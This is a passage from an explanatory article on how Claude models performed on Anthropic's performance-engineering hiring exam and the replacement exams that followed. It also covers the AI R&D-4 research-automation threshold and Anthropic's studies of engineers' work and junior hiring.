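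The result still doesn't show whether a model or an expert would score higher with unlimited time, because the multiplier measures how quickly a model reaches the expert's score and gives no extra credit for going far beyond it. Newer models do seem to make better use of long runs. After 30 hours of computing, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

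People were still better at some of the work. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was due to chance. The experts were no more original than the models, at least by the standard Jaffe and Sherburn used. They had a model compare 540 final submissions from 18 models with the published literature, and none contained a new component, nor did any of the experts' submissions.

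Like the exam, *TasteVal* normally gives a clear score after each attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models on four of the tasks without showing them their scores, telling them only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, but with so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. Experts did not attempt these versions and might also have done worse on them.

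## What the score says about engineering jobs and AI research

Anthropic wrote in the launch announcement that, although the exam leaves out some skills, the result "raises questions about how AI will change engineering as a profession". Alex Albert of Anthropic told VentureBeat that the result was "kind of a sign, maybe," of what was to come.

Anthropic cares about a candidate's score because it is evidence of how well the candidate would do future work, but it is less clear that a model's score can be interpreted the same way.

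### A test made for people

In TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), Ben Dickson objected to judging language models by tests designed for humans. The objection has some merit for a hiring exam. No employer needs a faster tree search on an imaginary chip, but the exam is useful because abilities tend to be correlated in people. Someone who can master an unfamiliar machine in an hour can probably also trace a bug through a real compiler, and will probably notice when a project is going wrong. Anthropic relied on this correlation when it hired undergraduates based on their exam results. A model's abilities may not be correlated in the same way, so it could earn a record score without cheating and still be poor at the rest of the job.

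A defender of the exam can reply that it is a work sample, unlike an IQ test, whose puzzles don't come up at work. Hume built it to resemble what performance engineers do, so a high score is direct evidence of skill at that part of the job, whether a person or a model earns it. This argument doesn't depend on how different abilities correlate, but it applies only to work that resembles the exam, which means self-contained programs with a clear goal and an automatic score.

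Hume's search for a new exam happened to test both arguments.

### The replacement exams

Some of Hume's colleagues wanted to ban AI tools. Hume didn't, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. People also still played a vital role in the team's work, so Hume thought they should be able to stand out while using AI.

Hume had seen models catch up before. In 2023, Hume wrote a live interview question meant to test problem solving more than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions aren't AI-resistant either.

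The first replacement for the take-home exam came from one of Hume's trickier kernel optimizations at Anthropic. The task was to transpose data (swap its rows and columns) in a TPU's two-dimensional registers while avoiding bank conflicts, the delays that occur when several requests go to the same section of memory at once. With Claude's help, Hume turned this into a problem on a simulated machine in less than a day. Claude Opus 4.5 then transposed the whole computation instead of the data, an optimization Hume hadn't thought of. That wouldn't have worked in the real case, so Hume changed the problem to rule it out. The model made progress on the new version but missed the most efficient solution until Hume let it think for longer.

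Hume later decided the problem had been a bad choice. Engineers on many platforms have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts, so the model had plenty of training data to draw on. But employers have little reason to care where a skill comes from. The model had solved a second problem based on real kernel work, as one would expect if the exam is a fair work sample.

For version 3, Hume wanted something much less familiar, so he borrowed from the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. In one of them, *Shenzhen I/O*, the player spreads a program over several chips, each with room for about ten instructions and one or two stored values. Storage is so scarce that players may use the program's current position to record information. The puzzles in version 3 also have a tiny instruction set, and candidates try to use as few instructions as possible. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first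 puzzle, which was medium to hard. Hume wrote more puzzles and had colleagues verify that people who knew them less well than Hume did could still beat the model.

Candidates get no debugging tools, only a check that their solution is valid. They can add print statements to the program or ask a model to build an interactive debugger in a few minutes. The exam partly tests how well they judge which tools they need. Hume reports that early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' previous work.

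The model's failure fits Dickson's objection, since anyone would expect a person who matched the record on version 2 to do well on version 3. But Hume was looking for a problem that Claude would fail, so the result shows that such gaps existed but not how common they were in engineering. To find one, Hume also had to give up much of the original's realism, and regretted it. Hume thinks the original worked because it resembled real work, and that version 3 works because it simulates novel work.

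Hume's published tests of version 3 cover only Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has released much stronger models since. Hume was already wondering in January 2026 how long the new exam would last. In October 2026, another Anthropic manager, Felix Rieseberg, dropped coding interviews for his team.

### The threshold for automating AI research

Performance engineering is also part of AI research, because faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. The exam score is therefore relevant to whether Claude Opus 4.5 crosses AI R&D-4, a threshold in Anthropic's 2025 safety policy. A model crosses it if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. Anthropic would then have to argue that the model was aligned or monitored well enough not to pose an unacceptable risk by pursuing goals of its own.

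Anthropic uses automated tests to rule out that a model has reached this threshold. A model that fails short research tasks can't replace a researcher, but passing them doesn't show that it can. Anthropic reported in the system card that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly reached the scores at which the tests can no longer rule out the threshold. Its best speedup on a kernel optimization task was 252-fold. Anthropic describes that task separately from the hiring exam, so the two results shouldn't be treated as one.

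Because the tests were nearly exhausted, Anthropic asked 18 employees who were among the heaviest users of the model in Claude Code whether it could fully automate an entry-level, remote-only research or engineering job. None believed it could, and they said it lacked a holistic grasp of goals. Anthropic agreed. It expected the model to have serious trouble investigating problems, communicating and collaborating as a junior researcher would, and to lose coherence over several weeks of work.

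The survey is good evidence for Dickson's objection. A person who had outscored every candidate on the exam would be an obvious hire, probably for a job well above entry level, but the people who knew the model best didn't think it could fill even an entry-level job.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research criticized the published evidence as thin. The survey covered only 18 people, all of whom worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Their answers about full automation also don't show whether the model does half of a junior researcher's work or nearly all of it. But heavy users see failures that would never come up in a two-hour test.

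Anthropic thought that a better harness might bring models close to the threshold. It also expected models to soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can, but to remain limited on much longer work. The hiring exam is clearly a well-defined short task, since it has a two-hour limit and an exact score. Models have since improved on longer work. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 outpaced the best experts on research tasks that allowed 40 hours of computing, so the staff survey is a judgment about one model in late 2025.

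In the system card, Anthropic also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These reports make the argument about misaligned goals that crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required, so Anthropic no longer needs its tests or staff to determine exactly when a model crosses it.

### How Anthropic's engineers divided the work

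Eight days after announcing the exam result, Anthropic (2025) published *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. For the study, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. It also analyzed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from February and August. The best models available at the time were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the study shows which work engineers were willing to give to a slightly weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5, but not how Opus 4.5 itself affected their jobs.

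On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year earlier, and that it made them 50 percent more productive, up from 20 percent. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They tended to delegate tasks whose results were easy to check and keep high-level design for themselves. By that standard, the hiring exam is close to an ideal task to delegate, because a script checks the answer.

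The transcripts show that engineers were giving the model more to do:

| Claude Code sessions at Anthropic | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Longest run of actions without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human messages per session | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Sessions for building new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Sessions for design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

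The productivity estimates are weaker evidence. Respondents weren't anonymous, enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer, and everyone had to remember how they had worked a year before. METR had already found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up. Anthropic's firmer evidence is that the number of code changes each engineer completed per day rose 67 percent when its engineering organization adopted Claude Code. But respondents estimated that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, so a rise in output doesn't mean the company needed proportionally fewer engineers.

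Several interviewees worried about people at the start of their careers. One senior engineer could recognize Claude's mistakes only because of years spent programming "the hard way", and thought a junior engineer would need deliberate effort to develop the same judgment.

### Junior hiring and agent hours

The next study of the company's staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), reported in October that junior positions had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. According to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires after early 2025, and from 21 to 14 percent of technical staff.

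Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so a smaller share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them. If technical hiring also tripled, a fall in the junior share of those hires from 27 to 9 percent would leave the number of junior hires unchanged. The number of juniors on staff almost certainly rose. Technical employees fell from 61 to 56 percent of the workforce, so if the whole workforce tripled over the same period, Anthropic had about 1.8 times as many junior technical employees as before.

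AI still seems to have reduced demand for engineers. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI. The timing also suggests a link. Job postings for juniors fell especially sharply from December 2025, just after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and people in core technical teams began talking about lower demand in January.

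Performance engineers felt the change more than most, according to a Chinese account of the study, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. One interviewee said it had changed, almost overnight, the kind of people the team needed. This is the closest published link between the skill the exam measures and actual jobs, but it comes from one of only 17 interviews. Other things were also changing. For example, a fast-growing, increasingly famous company can probably attract more experienced applicants, which would lower the junior share even without AI.

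Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They added up the running time of sessions that employees directed, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and compared the total with a 40-hour week for each employee. Shorter waits apparently count as work. The agents in these sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person, as 华尔街见闻 also reports. Agents may therefore have been active for as little as 1.2 hours per employee hour, depending on how much of that waiting the six hours include.

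Even an active hour is hard to value, because one person can run several agents at once and use only some of what they produce. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

Wilmers and colleagues have better evidence on output. They followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who had not yet adopted them. They compared each engineer's output across months, after removing changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters began submitting significantly more code. To check quality, the researchers compared agent-written and handwritten code by the same person, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no significant difference in how much of each was deleted or reversed within 90 days.

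This design removes fixed differences between engineers, such as talent, but not differences in when they adopt an agent. An engineer might start using one at the beginning of a project that needs a lot of code, when their output would have risen anyway. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that "tool adoption is not random" and that more code doesn't necessarily mean better code or more business. Their comparison also measures the effect of adopting an agent with all its abilities. Neither this study nor the 2025 study isolates the effect of a model getting better at the kind of optimization the exam tests.

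Hiring managers have been putting more weight on autonomy and judgment and less on technical expertise and implementation. If that continues, exams like version 2 would be less useful to Anthropic for identifying the people it wants, even if no model could pass them.

### Beyond one company

Anthropic sells the product whose effects it is studying. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the October study and its framing, when the company was expected to go public within weeks. The study does contain some unflattering admissions, including that none of the company's measures to protect its staff directly address the slowdown in junior hiring.

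Even with perfect data, Anthropic would be a poor stand-in for the labor market. Its engineers get new models early and know unusually well how to use them. Because the company is growing rapidly, it can need fewer people for a given task and still hire more overall, whereas a company with steady sales might cut jobs. The 2025 study itself says that its findings probably don't generalize to other organizations.

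Elsewhere, people use AI for much less than it could do. In a March 2026 study of the wider economy, Anthropic compared the tasks that language models could theoretically perform with what people actually used Claude for. Models could theoretically perform 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but actual use fell well short of that. Four months later, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the October study, had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the US labor market (Fortune, 2026). Unemployment in June was 4.2 percent, and there was roughly one job opening for every unemployed person.
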